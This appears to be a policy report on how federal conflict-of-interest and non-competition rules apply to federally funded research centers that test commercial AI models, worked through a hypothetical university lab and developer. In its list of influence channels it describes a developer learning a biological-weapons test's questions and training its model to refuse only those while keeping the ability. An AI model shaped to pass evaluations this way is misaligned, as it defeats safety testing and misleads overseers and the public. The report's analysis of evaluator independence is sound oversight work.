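# Conflict-of-interest rules and the neutrality of federally funded research centers that test commercial AI

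## What are FFRDCs, and what does independence from AI developers mean?

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a long-term research body that the US government funds and an outside organization runs. The model goes back to the Second World War, and its best-known example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. Universities, non-profits and companies now run such centers for the Departments of Energy and Defense, NASA and several other agencies.

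Some FFRDCs now test commercial AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. Some of these centers also buy from AI companies or share research with them. The government also has its own testing institute, CAISI, inside the Commerce Department. Both the FFRDCs and CAISI need something from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them). It is not obvious which of the two those companies could sway more easily.

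### Sponsors and operators

Every FFRDC has a sponsor and an operator. The sponsor is the federal agency that sets up, funds and oversees the center. The operator is the university, non-profit or company that runs it under contract. Together they write a sponsoring agreement, which defines the center's purpose, limits and duties.

The rules for FFRDCs are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US government purchasing. Under section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC meets a special long-term research need that an agency's own staff and existing contractors cannot meet as effectively. The operator must run the center as an autonomous organization or as a separate, identifiable unit of a larger parent. Several agencies may share a center if one acts as primary sponsor. Anyone else who pays for particular work there, inside or outside government,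 is a "nonsponsor", as an AI company would be if it paid a national laboratory to test its model.

Three examples give an idea of the range:

- Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department, and its operator, in the list of laboratories by NLDC (2021), the council of the laboratories' directors, is a company called Triad National Security, LLC.
- The Software Engineering Institute, with a staff of roughly 700, does applied software and AI research for the Defense Department under Carnegie Mellon University.
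- The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, a small center on a few tens of millions of dollars a year, works for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under the non-profit MITRE.

The details of the last two come from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which proposes a new FFRDC devoted to AI. MITRE also operates a center for the Department of Homeland Security, so one operator can be accountable to several sponsors at once.

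The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and all but the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) are FFRDCs. Anderson's *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory* explains that the government both owns and operates NETL, while contractors operate the other 16. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* describes "the laboratories" generally as FFRDCs under management and operating contracts, but NETL falls outside the definition because it has no outside operator. For the rest of the government, the official list is the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) keeps up to date. Readers can sort it by sponsor and type of operator.

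Sponsors vary in how much they direct the work. The Federation of American Scientists cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors set only "the what", meaning the research objectives, and leave "the how" to the laboratory. NASA, for instance, decided to send a new rover to Mars and gave the Caltech-managed Jet Propulsion Laboratory the job of building and operating it. The Energy Department has drawn complaints of micromanagement since it began overseeing its own centers more closely. Under the same division in AI testing, the sponsor would decide that a model needs a biosecurity test, and the laboratory would decide which experiments to run. A developer that wanted a more favorable result could try to influence either decision.

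### How an FFRDC differs from other testers

An agency runs a government laboratory such as NETL directly rather than through an operator, so the staff are federal employees and federal rules on hiring and pay apply to them. The pay rules matter in AI because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that covers the vast majority of government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can offer pay closer to market rates, which is one of the main reasons to set one up.

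The FAR encourages long relationships between the government and an FFRDC, whereas an ordinary contractor does a defined job and moves on. It also gives the center access, beyond what an ordinary contractor would have, to government data, other suppliers' sensitive and proprietary data, federal employees and facilities. In exchange, the center accepts duties that most contractors do not. One is to stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, which are outside interests that could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage.

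Private evaluators, the companies and non-profits that test AI models on their own account or for a customer, have no sponsor. They can choose their clients, including the developer of the model they are testing. They also lack the steady public funding that FFRDCs receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes the centers as dependent on federal support. NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026) reports that the federal government supplied about 98% of the $23.5 billion that FFRDCs spent on research in fiscal year 2020. Businesses supplied $173 million, or 0.7%, down from 1.1% five years earlier.

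Those figures make it unlikely that AI companies could buy influence over FFRDCs as a class. They are weaker evidence about any one laboratory, since a small AI group inside a large center could still get most of its funding from one company. The figures also cover only the money that FFRDCs receive, not what they spend on AI developers' products.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that an FFRDC can recruit from the same pools as industry while remaining "independent of commercial interests". These aims are in tension because the researchers who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them, and some hold shares in those companies, as the Federation notes when it explains why government has trouble employing them. Hiring these researchers through an FFRDC's operator instead of the government is easier, but it does not address their shareholdings.

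### CAISSI, the institute inside government

An in-government institute is a testing body that a department staffs with its own employees. The American one for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards.

The institute has had three names in less than two years. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed that month. The latest change followed President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026, which directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI,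 according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The new name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) by October 12, so the renaming probably fell within those two weeks.

The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the institute "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign systems and looks for hidden backdoors in them. It coordinates with other agencies, including the Energy Department, which sponsors the national laboratories, so CAISSI and the laboratories can work on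 the same problem.

Some of CAISI's other tasks are to promote American industry. Its staff help industry develop voluntary standards, represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for American dominance of international standards. They can still run sound tests, but the people who may have to report a serious flaw in an American model work for an office that also has a duty to help the company that made it.

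### Three meanings of "independent"

The FAR requires an FFRDC to operate "with objectivity and independence" but does not specify from whom it must be independent. People who argue about AI testing often use "independence" to mean different things, and a tester can have one kind without the others.

Independence from the developer means that the company whose model is being tested cannot change what the tester examines, finds or reports. A useful check is to ask whether a company that badly wanted a different result could do anything to make that result more likely.

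Independence from the sponsor means the same freedom from the agency that pays for the work, and from the White House above it. This independence is weak at FFRDCs, almost by design, because nearly all their money is federal. It is weaker still at an institute inside the government, such as CAISSI. Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISSI about six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information.

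Even-handedness means treating rival companies alike. A tester can be independent of every company and still fail to do this. In 2026 the institute, then still called CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had no obvious influence over its American testers, but an office whose mandate includes American dominance of standards has a reason to judge a Chinese model more harshly than an American one. Readers of the assessment can reasonably take that into account, though the mandate is not evidence that the testers got anything wrong.

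The question here is mainly about independence from the developer. The other two matter because a company can act through them. Suppose a developer has nothing to offer a laboratory and no way to threaten it. It can still ask the White House to have the sponsor narrow a test or put it off. Such conversations are easy to arrange: Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the renaming order followed a White House summit with top technology executives. (Nobody in the Reuters story connects the planned move of CAISSI's officials with developers. The reason that a White House official gave was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.)

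A tester can also lose its independence in a subtler way, by treating developers unevenly. If one developer helps design the tester's first evaluation, the test may suit that developer's model. Competitors would then face a standard shaped by a rival, even though the tester took no money and meant to be fair.

### Six channels of influence

A channel of influence is a way a developer could sway a tester. Six channels apply to both FFRDCs and in-government institutes, though to different degrees. The examples below are hypothetical.

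1. Money. A developer may pay for a tester's work, or for other research at the same organization. A laboratory team that depends on one AI company's contract for half its salaries might soften a finding that could cost it the contract.

2. Access to models. Outsiders can test a released product, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, or a version without its safeguards. A company that disliked a tester's last report could allow three days with the next model where it had earlier allowed three weeks.

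3. Staff. Testers may own shares in a developer, come from one or hope to join one. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at an AI company next year has a reason not to embarrass it this year, and the pay gap makes that job attractive.

4. Privileged information. Testing gives each side knowledge that outsiders lack. A developer that learned the questions in a biological weapons test beforehand could train its model to refuse exactly those questions and leave the underlying ability in place.

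5. Other business. The tester, or the operator behind it, may deal with the developer on matters that have nothing to do with the test. A laboratory that has just bought a company's chatbot for thousands of its scientists would be criticizing its own purchase if it reported that the same model leaks confidential data.

6. Control of publication. A contract may let the developer review, delay or block what the tester publishes. A company with a right to 60 days' review could keep a report of a dangerous flaw from the public until well after the model's launch.

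None of these requires bad faith. A tester who wants to stay on good terms with a developer may give it the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result without thinking of this as a favor. A tester also cannot shut all six on its own. It can turn down a contract, make its staff sell their shares and refuse to let anyone edit its reports, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over voluntarily or is legally compelled to. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary.

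## What do conflict-of-interest rules require of an FFRDC's operator?

Federal purchasing law treats some of these channels as organizational conflicts of interest. An FFRDC's operator must follow a short set of provisions specific to FFRDCs and a longer body of general law that covers almost every kind of federal contractor. Most of the general law comes from disputes over which company should win a contract, so it only partly fits AI testing.

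In a hypothetical case, Ashdown University operates an FFRDC for the Energy Department. The department asks the center to test whether a new model from Quillon, a frontier AI developer, could help someone make a biological weapon. Quillon is also paying $12 million over three years to Ashdown's robotics institute, which is on the main campus and outside the FFRDC. The center's testers do no robotics work, and nobody at Quillon has mentioned the robotics money when discussing the test.

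### Duties that apply only to FFRDCs

In return for special access to government and supplier data, an FFRDC is required by section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to be objective, independent and free of conflicts of interest, and to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. In AI testing, the supplier data could include an unreleased model or a developer's notes on how its safeguards work. A developer would have good reason to withhold these from a laboratory that might let a competitor see them, so the duties help the laboratory get access as well as protecting the government.

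The section does not define objectivity or give steps for identifying a conflict. The requirement of a separate unit helps Ashdown, whose center has its own staff and budget. But the university's president and trustees may still oversee both the center and the robotics institute, and they want Quillon to renew its grant.

*Sponsoring agreements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) requires the sponsoring agreement or the sponsor's policies to cover five things: the center's purpose, how the relationship would end, what happens to retained earnings, a ban on competing with industry, and whether the center may work for nonsponsors. The list does not include conflicts of interest. A sponsor worried about AI companies' money could use the item on nonsponsors to keep for-profit customers out of the center, but this would not affect the robotics grant, because the institute is not part of the center.

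The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* requires a sponsor to ensure that several conditions are met before it sets up an FFRDC or changes its basic mission, including that the government has enough expertise of its own to evaluate the center's work "adequately and objectively". But a department that turns to an FFRDC because it lacks its own AI researchers will struggle to notice if the center tests a model too leniently.

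The operator must also disclose its affairs "(as an FFRDC)" to the primary sponsor. Whether the Energy Department learns of Quillon's grant could depend on how that phrase is read. Ashdown could argue that the robotics institute's income is the university's business and unrelated to the FFRDC. The department could reply that section 35.017 requires "full disclosure", and that a payment from the company under test bears on the center's objectivity whichever part of the university receives it. The wording supports either reading. A careful sponsor would avoid the dispute by requiring the operator, in the sponsoring agreement, to report any AI developer's payments to any of its units.

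The sponsor must review the center before extending the agreement, which can run for at most five years at a time. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the review "should" include an assessment of the center's ability to maintain its objectivity and independence, which is weaker than the "shall" that makes the review itself compulsory. The same item covers the center's quick response, up-to-date expertise and familiarity with the sponsor's needs, and there is no standard for measuring any of them. Quillon could also release several generations of AI models between reviews.

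After the review, the head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to keep sponsoring the center. An agency that no longer needs the center can transfer it to another agency or phase it out. An operator has little reason to fear either step over one badly handled AI test, because both are drastic, especially for a laboratory with thousands of staff and other duties such as maintaining nuclear weapons.

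### The three categories of conflict

The general rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026). They apply to companies and non-profits, including non-profits funded largely by the government, so they cover a university like Ashdown. Subpart 9.5 lists technical evaluation among the kinds of work in which conflicts are more likely.

The law firm Steptoe, in *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, describes these regulations as basically unchanged since the 1960s. Much of the guidance therefore comes from bid protests, in which a company challenges a federal contract award before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or the Court of Federal Claims. An earlier Department of Defense proposal traces the types of conflict to a 1995 GAO decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*.

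There are three types. A proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), defines them roughly as follows:

- Impaired objectivity: a contractor or its affiliate has a financial or other interest that might keep it from giving the government impartial advice or doing the work objectively.
- Biased ground rules: while working on one government contract, a contractor or its affiliate influences the requirements or selection criteria for another, and could tilt that competition in its own favor.
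- Unequal access to information: a contractor or its affiliate has information from the government that other bidders lack and that may help it win a contract.

Impaired objectivity damages the work itself, so it can arise in AI testing at any time. Biased ground rules and unequal access to information damage a competition for another contract, so they arise mainly when the government is going to buy something.

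### Impaired objectivity: the robotics grant

*Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026), by the law firm Ward & Berry, defines this type of conflict as one in which a contractor cannot advise an agency objectively because the advice could benefit the contractor or harm its competitors. Ashdown might lose the rest of its $12 million if the center reported that Quillon's model was dangerous. To establish a conflict, nobody would have to show that the testers softened the report.

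The specific rule on evaluation services in subpart 9.5 does not quite cover this case. It bars a contractor from evaluating its own offers of products or services, or a competitor's, without safeguards to ensure objectivity. Ashdown sells no AI models, and Quillon funds it rather than competing with it. A safety test is also not necessarily an evaluation of an offer, since Quillon may not be trying to sell the department anything.

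One of the examples at the end of the subpart is a closer match. In it, a contractor helps a regulator process license applications, and the agency should prohibit the contractor from consulting for any of the applicants during the job and for a reasonable period afterwards. By analogy, Ashdown should take no money from Quillon while testing Quillon's model. But the example is only an analogy, and the subpart leaves the decision in each case to the "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion" of the contracting officer, the official who awards and administers the contract.

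Ashdown's best defense is the separation between its units. The testers' salaries do not depend on Quillon, and they may not even know about the grant. But the contractor is the whole university, and someone at the top can influence both units. The separation offers little protection if one vice president approves the center's budget and also negotiates with Quillon. It is stronger if the center has its own board and the university's leaders cannot see a report before the Energy Department does.

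The simplest remedy is to avoid the conflict. Ashdown could recuse itself, and the department could give the test to another laboratory whose operator has no money from Quillon. The Federal Register notice lists two other techniques that resemble current practice: writing the task so that it does not require subjective judgment, and taking advice from more than one contractor. In an AI test, fixed questions and a fixed scoring key would remove some of the judgment, but the testers would still decide how many times to try a question, what tools the model may use and how hard to work at getting around its safeguards. A second laboratory that made those choices independently would be a better check.

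Firewalls, which stop information from passing between parts of an organization, are less useful here. A firewall could keep the testers from learning about the grant, but the university's leaders would already know about it and would still want the money. To deal with the conflict, Ashdown would also have to keep those leaders out of decisions about the test, the report and the testers' careers.

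Another option is divestment, in which the contractor gives up the interest that causes the conflict. This can fail if it is incomplete, as the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *OCI Mitigation Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2006). In the *Greenleaf* case, an agency chose a contractor whose owner also owned a company the contractor would oversee. The agency made the owner sell that company, but the company would still make a stream of payments to him. The GAO found that the conflict remained because the owner had an interest in keeping the company able to pay.

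If Ashdown ended the robotics project but Quillon still owed it two installments, the Energy Department would have a similar problem. The comparison is imperfect because a bad test result is unlikely to bankrupt a large AI company. The greater risk is that Quillon would find a reason not to pay, or would take its next project to another university. A divestment plan would have to address that risk too, for instance by barring Ashdown from accepting new money from Quillon for two years after the test.

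### Biased ground rules: when a test becomes a purchasing standard

Now suppose the Energy Department wants to buy AI assistants for its staff and accepts only models that pass the Ashdown center's test. Quillon bids, with Ashdown's robotics institute as a subcontractor. (An operator's units outside its FFRDC may compete for federal work even where the FFRDC may not.) Ashdown could then profit from a competition whose standard it wrote.

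The rules were written for this kind of situation. Under subpart 9.5, a contractor that writes complete specifications for an existing product may not supply that product, as main contractor or subcontractor, for a reasonable time that includes at least the first production contract. In one of the examples, a company draws up the performance criteria for a purchase of computer equipment, and the agency should then exclude that company from the purchase. The robotics institute would probably have to leave the bid. The exclusion would apply to Ashdown, though, and Quillon could continue without it.

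It is harder to stop a developer from shaping the test. Quillon's engineers might know better than anyone how to measure what their model can do, and the center might want their help. Subpart 9.5 contains several exceptions for such cases:

- A company may supply specifications or data about its own product if the government requests them.
- Companies may help to write specifications as representatives of their industry if government officials supervise and control the work.
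- A company that helped to write a work statement, the description of what the government wants done, may still bid if more than one contractor took part.
- A company that did the development work may go on to supply the product, because its head start is unavoidable and the rules do not treat it as unfair.

These exceptions are reasonable because the government would otherwise have to write technical standards without the people who understand the technology. But they also give leading developers a lot of room to favor themselves. Three large companies could help write a test that suits all three of their models and puts a fourth company at a disadvantage, and the participation of several companies would count in their favor.

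If the department never buys anything based on the test, the category does not apply. A biased test might still mislead the public about which models are safe, but that is a problem under the conflict rules only if the bias came from an interest that impaired the tester's objectivity.

### Unequal access to information: rivals' secrets and test questions

The Ashdown center has also tested models from two of Quillon's competitors, and it has confidential details of how they work and what they cost to run. If someone at the center passed these details to the robotics institute, the institute and Quillon could use them to prepare their bid.

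Subpart 9.5 requires a contractor that receives other companies' proprietary information while advising the government to make an agreement with each of those companies. The contractor must promise to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and to use it only for the purpose it was supplied for. The contracting officer must obtain copies of the agreements. In the subpart's example, a company studying the use of lasers in communications for an agency needs proprietary information from other firms in the field, and it must promise not to use that information when it sells lasers to the government.

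Firewalls work better here, because the problem is the movement of information. The center can use separate computers and locked offices, and can bar its staff from joining the institute's projects. This is easier because the center is already a separate unit and does not have to divide a single team in two. Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register, a bidder would also have to state whether anyone had breached a firewall it had agreed to maintain.

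The rules' category of "unfair competitive advantage" doesn't cover one of the worst leaks that could happen in AI testing, in which the developer gets the test questions beforehand. If Quillon got the center's questions, the test would be useless, but Quillon would have gained nothing in a competition for a federal contract. The Energy Department would have to rely on confidentiality clauses in its contract or, if the questions were classified, on the laws that protect secrets.

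### What the contracting officer can decide

Contracting officers must identify potential conflicts as early as possible and avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones before awarding a contract. Subpart 9.5 directs them to look first in government files and other readily available sources, such as trade journals, business directories and credit rating services. Quillon's grant to a robotics institute might appear in none of these. The officer could ask Ashdown directly, but under the subpart officers are also supposed to avoid burdensome requests for information and excessive paperwork. They must formally document their judgment only when a substantive issue exists.

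If an officer finds a significant conflict, the officer writes an analysis recommending a solution, which a more senior official must approve. The usual solution is to restrict the contractor's future work. The restriction has to end on a particular date or after a particular event, so the department could not bar Ashdown from working with AI developers indefinitely.

This procedure has a weakness when the contractor is an FFRDC, because the subpart concentrates on the period before an award. Ashdown may have held its contract for years when the department requests the Quillon test, and Quillon's grant may start even later. Agencies have their own clauses for conflicts that arise during a contract. The Federal Register notice cites the Energy Department's clause 952.209-72 (its number in January 2025) as already requiring disclosures comparable to those in the proposed rule. The proposed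 rule would require contractors to watch for new or overlooked conflicts and report them promptly, so having had no conflict at signing would not be enough. Ashdown would still have to recognize the grant as a conflict, and it might honestly believe that robotics has nothing to do with biosecurity.

The agency can also waive the rules. The request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, and the agency head or a designee must find that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. The agency head cannot delegate this power below the head of a contracting activity, the senior official in charge of an agency's purchasing office. An agency would be tempted to grant a waiver if Ashdown's center were the only one with the right biologists, security clearances and laboratories. The request and the decision go into the contract file, but subpart 9.5 does not require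 the agency to publish them, so readers of the center's report might never learn that the agency had knowingly accepted the conflict.

### Who could enforce the rules?

The Energy Department has the most power, since it can demand a mitigation plan, move the test elsewhere or decline to extend the contract. But it may be reluctant to act because it chose Ashdown, needs the test, and would be embarrassed to admit that a laboratory it oversees had a conflict.

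Companies that compete for government work have been an effective outside check on how agencies handle conflicts of interest. According to Ward & Berry, the GAO upheld three protests over impaired objectivity within about six months, including *Castro & Company* in November 2025 and the last of the three, *Solutions71*, in January 2026. *Organizational conflict of interest*, from the law blog Inside Government Contracts, concludes that agencies have wide discretion in investigating conflicts but must adequately document what they did. Suspicion alone will not win a protest. In May 2025 the GAO rejected Lockheed Martin's complaint about the Air Force's handling of potential conflicts because there were no "hard facts", as the law firm Pillsbury puts it in *Organizational Conflict of Interest (OCI)*.

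This check is mostly missing from AI testing. Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can protest a contract award. When a sponsor gives its own FFRDC a model to test under an existing contract, there are no other bidders. Neither a competitor of Quillon that thought the test was too lenient nor a member of the public would have an award to protest. The competitor could protest only if the department used the test to choose a supplier, perhaps a year or two later.

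The government can also sue a contractor that conceals a conflict, as it did in *United States v. SAIC*. The threat of a suit may deter Ashdown from lying about the grant, but it would not help if Ashdown disclosed everything and the contracting officer decided to go ahead.

### The law in December 2026

Congress tried to modernize the rules in December 2022 with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. In *Preventing the Fox From Guarding the Henhouse*, Prince, Ramish and colleagues (2025) link the Act to an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time. A laboratory that tests a model while its operator takes the developer's money is in a fairly similar position, although the Energy Department does not regulate AI companies.

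The Act required the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the FAR, to update the rules by June 2024. The Council missed the deadline and published its proposed rule on January 15, 2025. The proposal would move the rules from subpart 9.5 to a new subpart 3.12, beside those on business ethics and personal conflicts. The agencies had made a similar proposal in 2011 and withdrew it in 2021.

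Several parts of the proposal in the Federal Register would make Ashdown's position harder. The definition of impaired objectivity would expressly include the interests of a contractor's affiliates, which weakens the defense that the robotics institute is a different organization. A standard clause would require contractors to report conflicts that arise or come to light after the award. Contracting officers would have to consider conflicts again when they issue an order under an existing contract, which could lead to a new review for each AI test at an FFRDC if sponsors treated each test as an order. An approved mitigation plan would become part of the contract, so breaking it would be a breach.

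Another part of the proposal would make things easier for Ashdown by letting the contracting officer accept a risk of impaired objectivity if it was manageable and the expected benefit of using that contractor outweighed it. Case law now requires the officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. Under the proposal, an officer who badly wanted the Ashdown center's biologists could leave some of the conflict in place without asking the agency head for a waiver, unless the agency's own procedures required higher approval. This might be sensible for a routine study, but for a safety test whose value depends on people trusting it, the officer would be accepting a risk on behalf of many people outside the department.

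The proposal would also exempt subcontractors that sell ordinary commercial products or services from the disclosure duties. If the center bought subscriptions to Quillon's chatbot, Quillon would not have to disclose anything under the new clauses, but Ashdown would still have to consider whether the purchase gave it a conflict of its own.

None of this had taken effect by the summer of 2026. On July 20, four senators complained to the head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy that the Council had still not finished the rule, and asked for a timeline (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

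The Council is also rewriting the entire FAR under an executive order called Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement. In 2025 it began posting simplified versions of each part, which agencies could adopt as "deviations" before the formal rulemaking. The new Part 3 did not implement the conflict-of-interest proposal, as the law firm Fox Rothschild notes in *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. The new Part 9 still has a subpart 9.5, with sections numbered 9.500 to 9.508, according to a comparison of the old and new texts in Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025). The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, told its contracting officers in *Class Deviation* (2026) to use the new Part 9 from February 17, 2026, although the older wording remains in the official code.

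The formal rulemaking is under way. The first group of proposed rules, published on June 23, 2026, included Part 3, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The second group, published on September 18, included Part 9 and Part 35, where the FFRDC provisions are. The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that comments were due by October 19, that the Council had given no date for final rules, and that virtually all federal agencies had adopted the simplified versions. No final rule on Part 9, Part 35 or the 2022 Act appears to have followed by early December.

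The FFRDC provisions have therefore changed slightly in daily use. The *FAR Overhaul* moves them to a new subpart 35.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and keeps all the duties. The periodic review requirement is a little firmer, because the agency head must now base the decision to continue an FFRDC on a review that includes the assessment of objectivity, where the old text used "should".

Two other small changes could matter to AI developers. The old text gave "nonprofit or profit organizations" as examples of nonsponsors from which a center might accept work. The new examples include other federal agencies, state and local governments and non-profits, but not for-profit companies. A neighboring provision, which used to cover work for anyone other than the sponsor, now refers to work "for agencies other than its sponsor". A sponsor could take these changes as a reason to refuse a developer's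 money. They are unlikely to amount to a ban, because the list only gives examples and the definition of a nonsponsor still includes organizations outside the government.

The requirement of a separate unit has become less clear. The new policy section mentions an autonomous organization or separate unit only in connection with "an industrial firm", so a university might argue that the requirement does not apply to it. But the conditions for establishing a center still require separation for every kind of operator. Those conditions also still limit disclosure to the center's affairs "(as an FFRDC)", so Ashdown could argue that it need not mention the robotics grant.

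## What does the ban on competing with industry forbid?

Besides avoiding conflicts of interest, an FFRDC must not compete for most federal contracts. Companies without its special access to data and facilities would struggle to bid against it. The ban is also one of the better arguments for letting FFRDCs test commercial AI, because a developer can more safely share its secrets with a center that has no competing product to sell.

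### The text of the ban

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the sponsoring agreement or the sponsor's policies to prohibit the FFRDC from competing with any non-FFRDC organization "in response to a Federal agency request for proposal" (an invitation to bid for a contract). The only exception is a contract to operate an FFRDC. For example, if the Air Force invited bids to test chatbots and a private evaluator called Tarnbrook (also hypothetical) wanted the job, Ashdown's center could not bid against it.

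The ban need not cover the center's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries, so Ashdown's robotics institute may bid freely. Unless its sponsor forbids it, the center may also answer requests for information, in which an agency asks what is available or who could do a job. The center could therefore advise the Air Force on how to test chatbots, even though it could not bid for the work.

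This wording dates from February 1990, according to a 2002 edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The simplified text that agencies now use widens the ban slightly, to competing "for Federal contracts", whether or not the agency issued a formal request for proposal. It also states that FFRDCs "must not" use their privileged information or access to facilities to compete with the private sector, whereas the older policy stated only that such use was "not the Government's intent".

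The new text is more favorable to operators. Sponsors were previously "not required" to extend the ban to a parent organization but were free to do so, whereas the ban now "does not apply" to the parent's other activities. The Energy Department could still try to restrict the robotics institute through another clause in the sponsoring agreement, but it would have less support from the regulation.

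### The Defense Department's research laboratories

A 1994 law relaxed the ban for Defense Department centers that are mainly research laboratories. The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) names three of them: the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers may respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or transfer of technology.

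The Software Engineering Institute could probably compete for a contract to invent better ways of testing AI models. A routine job, such as checking chatbots before the Army buys them, would be harder to fit under the exception.

The exception weakens the claim that an FFRDC has no commercial rivals. AI companies may want the same research contracts. If a laboratory tests a company's model and bids against that company months later, it has a reason to make the company look bad, and it may have learned something useful about how the company works.

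### The Energy Department's test for outside work

The Energy Department has a separate test that matters more for AI because it covers work for companies as well as agencies. The department's laboratories can do reimbursable work, for which an outside customer pays the full cost. The department calls these jobs Strategic Partnership Projects. A department contract clause bars a laboratory's operator from doing reimbursable work that would put it in "direct competition with the domestic private sector". The operator also may not respond to a solicitation from another agency or a private organization if it involves what an earlier version of the clause called "direct comparative competition".

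When another federal agency wants work done at a Department of Energy laboratory, department regulations require that agency to certify that the work will not put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies. The department's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order dated August 5, requires a department official to reach the same conclusion and certify it in writing. That official must also find that the work fits the laboratory's mission, will not harm the department's own programs there and will not become a burden later. The laboratory's operator cannot make these findings because the order treats them as an inherently governmental task.

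The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) applies the same competition test to work for companies and other non-federal customers, and requires that the work be expected to benefit the laboratory's mission. If Quillon offered to pay the Ashdown center to test its new model, the center could accept only if it would not be competing directly with Tarnbrook or another American evaluator. The test would not protect a British evaluator, because it covers only the domestic private sector.

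The Department of Energy also puts the general rule into its contracts. Its *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024) bars a laboratory from using privileged information or government facilities to compete with private companies. This clause is not limited to federal contracts or reimbursable work, so it could apply to a laboratory that gives a product away.

### The Sandia case

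An FFRDC can break the ban without submitting its own bid. GAO's *Energy Compression Research Corporation* (1991) concerned a laboratory that took part as a subcontractor.

In January 1991 the Air Force asked for proposals to develop a testing device that emits high-energy microwaves. It expected the job to take 18 months and cost about $6 million. Three companies replied:

- TRW proposed a system that did not meet the technical requirements.
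- Energy Compression Research asked for $6.7 million. Its design had to coordinate 216 switches, and the Air Force's evaluators thought this too risky for a device that had to work outside a laboratory.
- Kaman Sciences asked for $4.7 million and needed only one switch, a solution that the Air Force's technical staff had not thought of.

Kaman's partner was Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department FFRDC. Sandia was to do $1.9 million of the work, about 40% of the total, apparently without charging a profit. Kaman won the contract, and Energy Compression Research protested.

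The Air Force argued that the ban applied only to main contractors and that the Energy Department had approved Sandia's involvement. The GAO rejected both arguments. The regulation does not distinguish between main contractors and subcontractors, so the GAO looked at how much the laboratory had affected the competition, technically and on cost. The evaluators had preferred Kaman because of expertise that Sandia supplied, and the simpler design had helped Kaman offer the lowest price.

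The Energy Department's approval carried little weight because Kaman had asked for it only after submitting the proposal and had not mentioned the Air Force competition. The department seems to have relied on general assurances from Kaman and Sandia that there would be no direct competition. The GAO found no evidence that either agency had considered how large Sandia's part in the bid was. An official who certifies an AI testing project today could make the same mistake if the laboratory described the work vaguely.

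Energy Compression Research won its protest but did not get the contract. It had filed too late to make the Air Force suspend the work, which was about half finished when the GAO ruled in November. The GAO therefore left the contract in place, allowing Sandia to continue, and awarded the company the costs of its proposal and its protest.

Applied to AI testing, the decision would probably prevent Tarnbrook from winning the Air Force's chatbot contract with a bid in which the Ashdown center designed all the difficult biology tests. The center might be allowed a minor role, such as lending Tarnbrook a secure room for a week, because that would be unlikely to decide the competition.

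The ban also has a large gap, because an agency that wants a particular laboratory may be able to hire it without holding a competition. The GAO noted that the Air Force could have negotiated with Kaman and Sandia alone if it had met the legal conditions for a purchase without competition.

### Does having nothing to sell make a center neutral?

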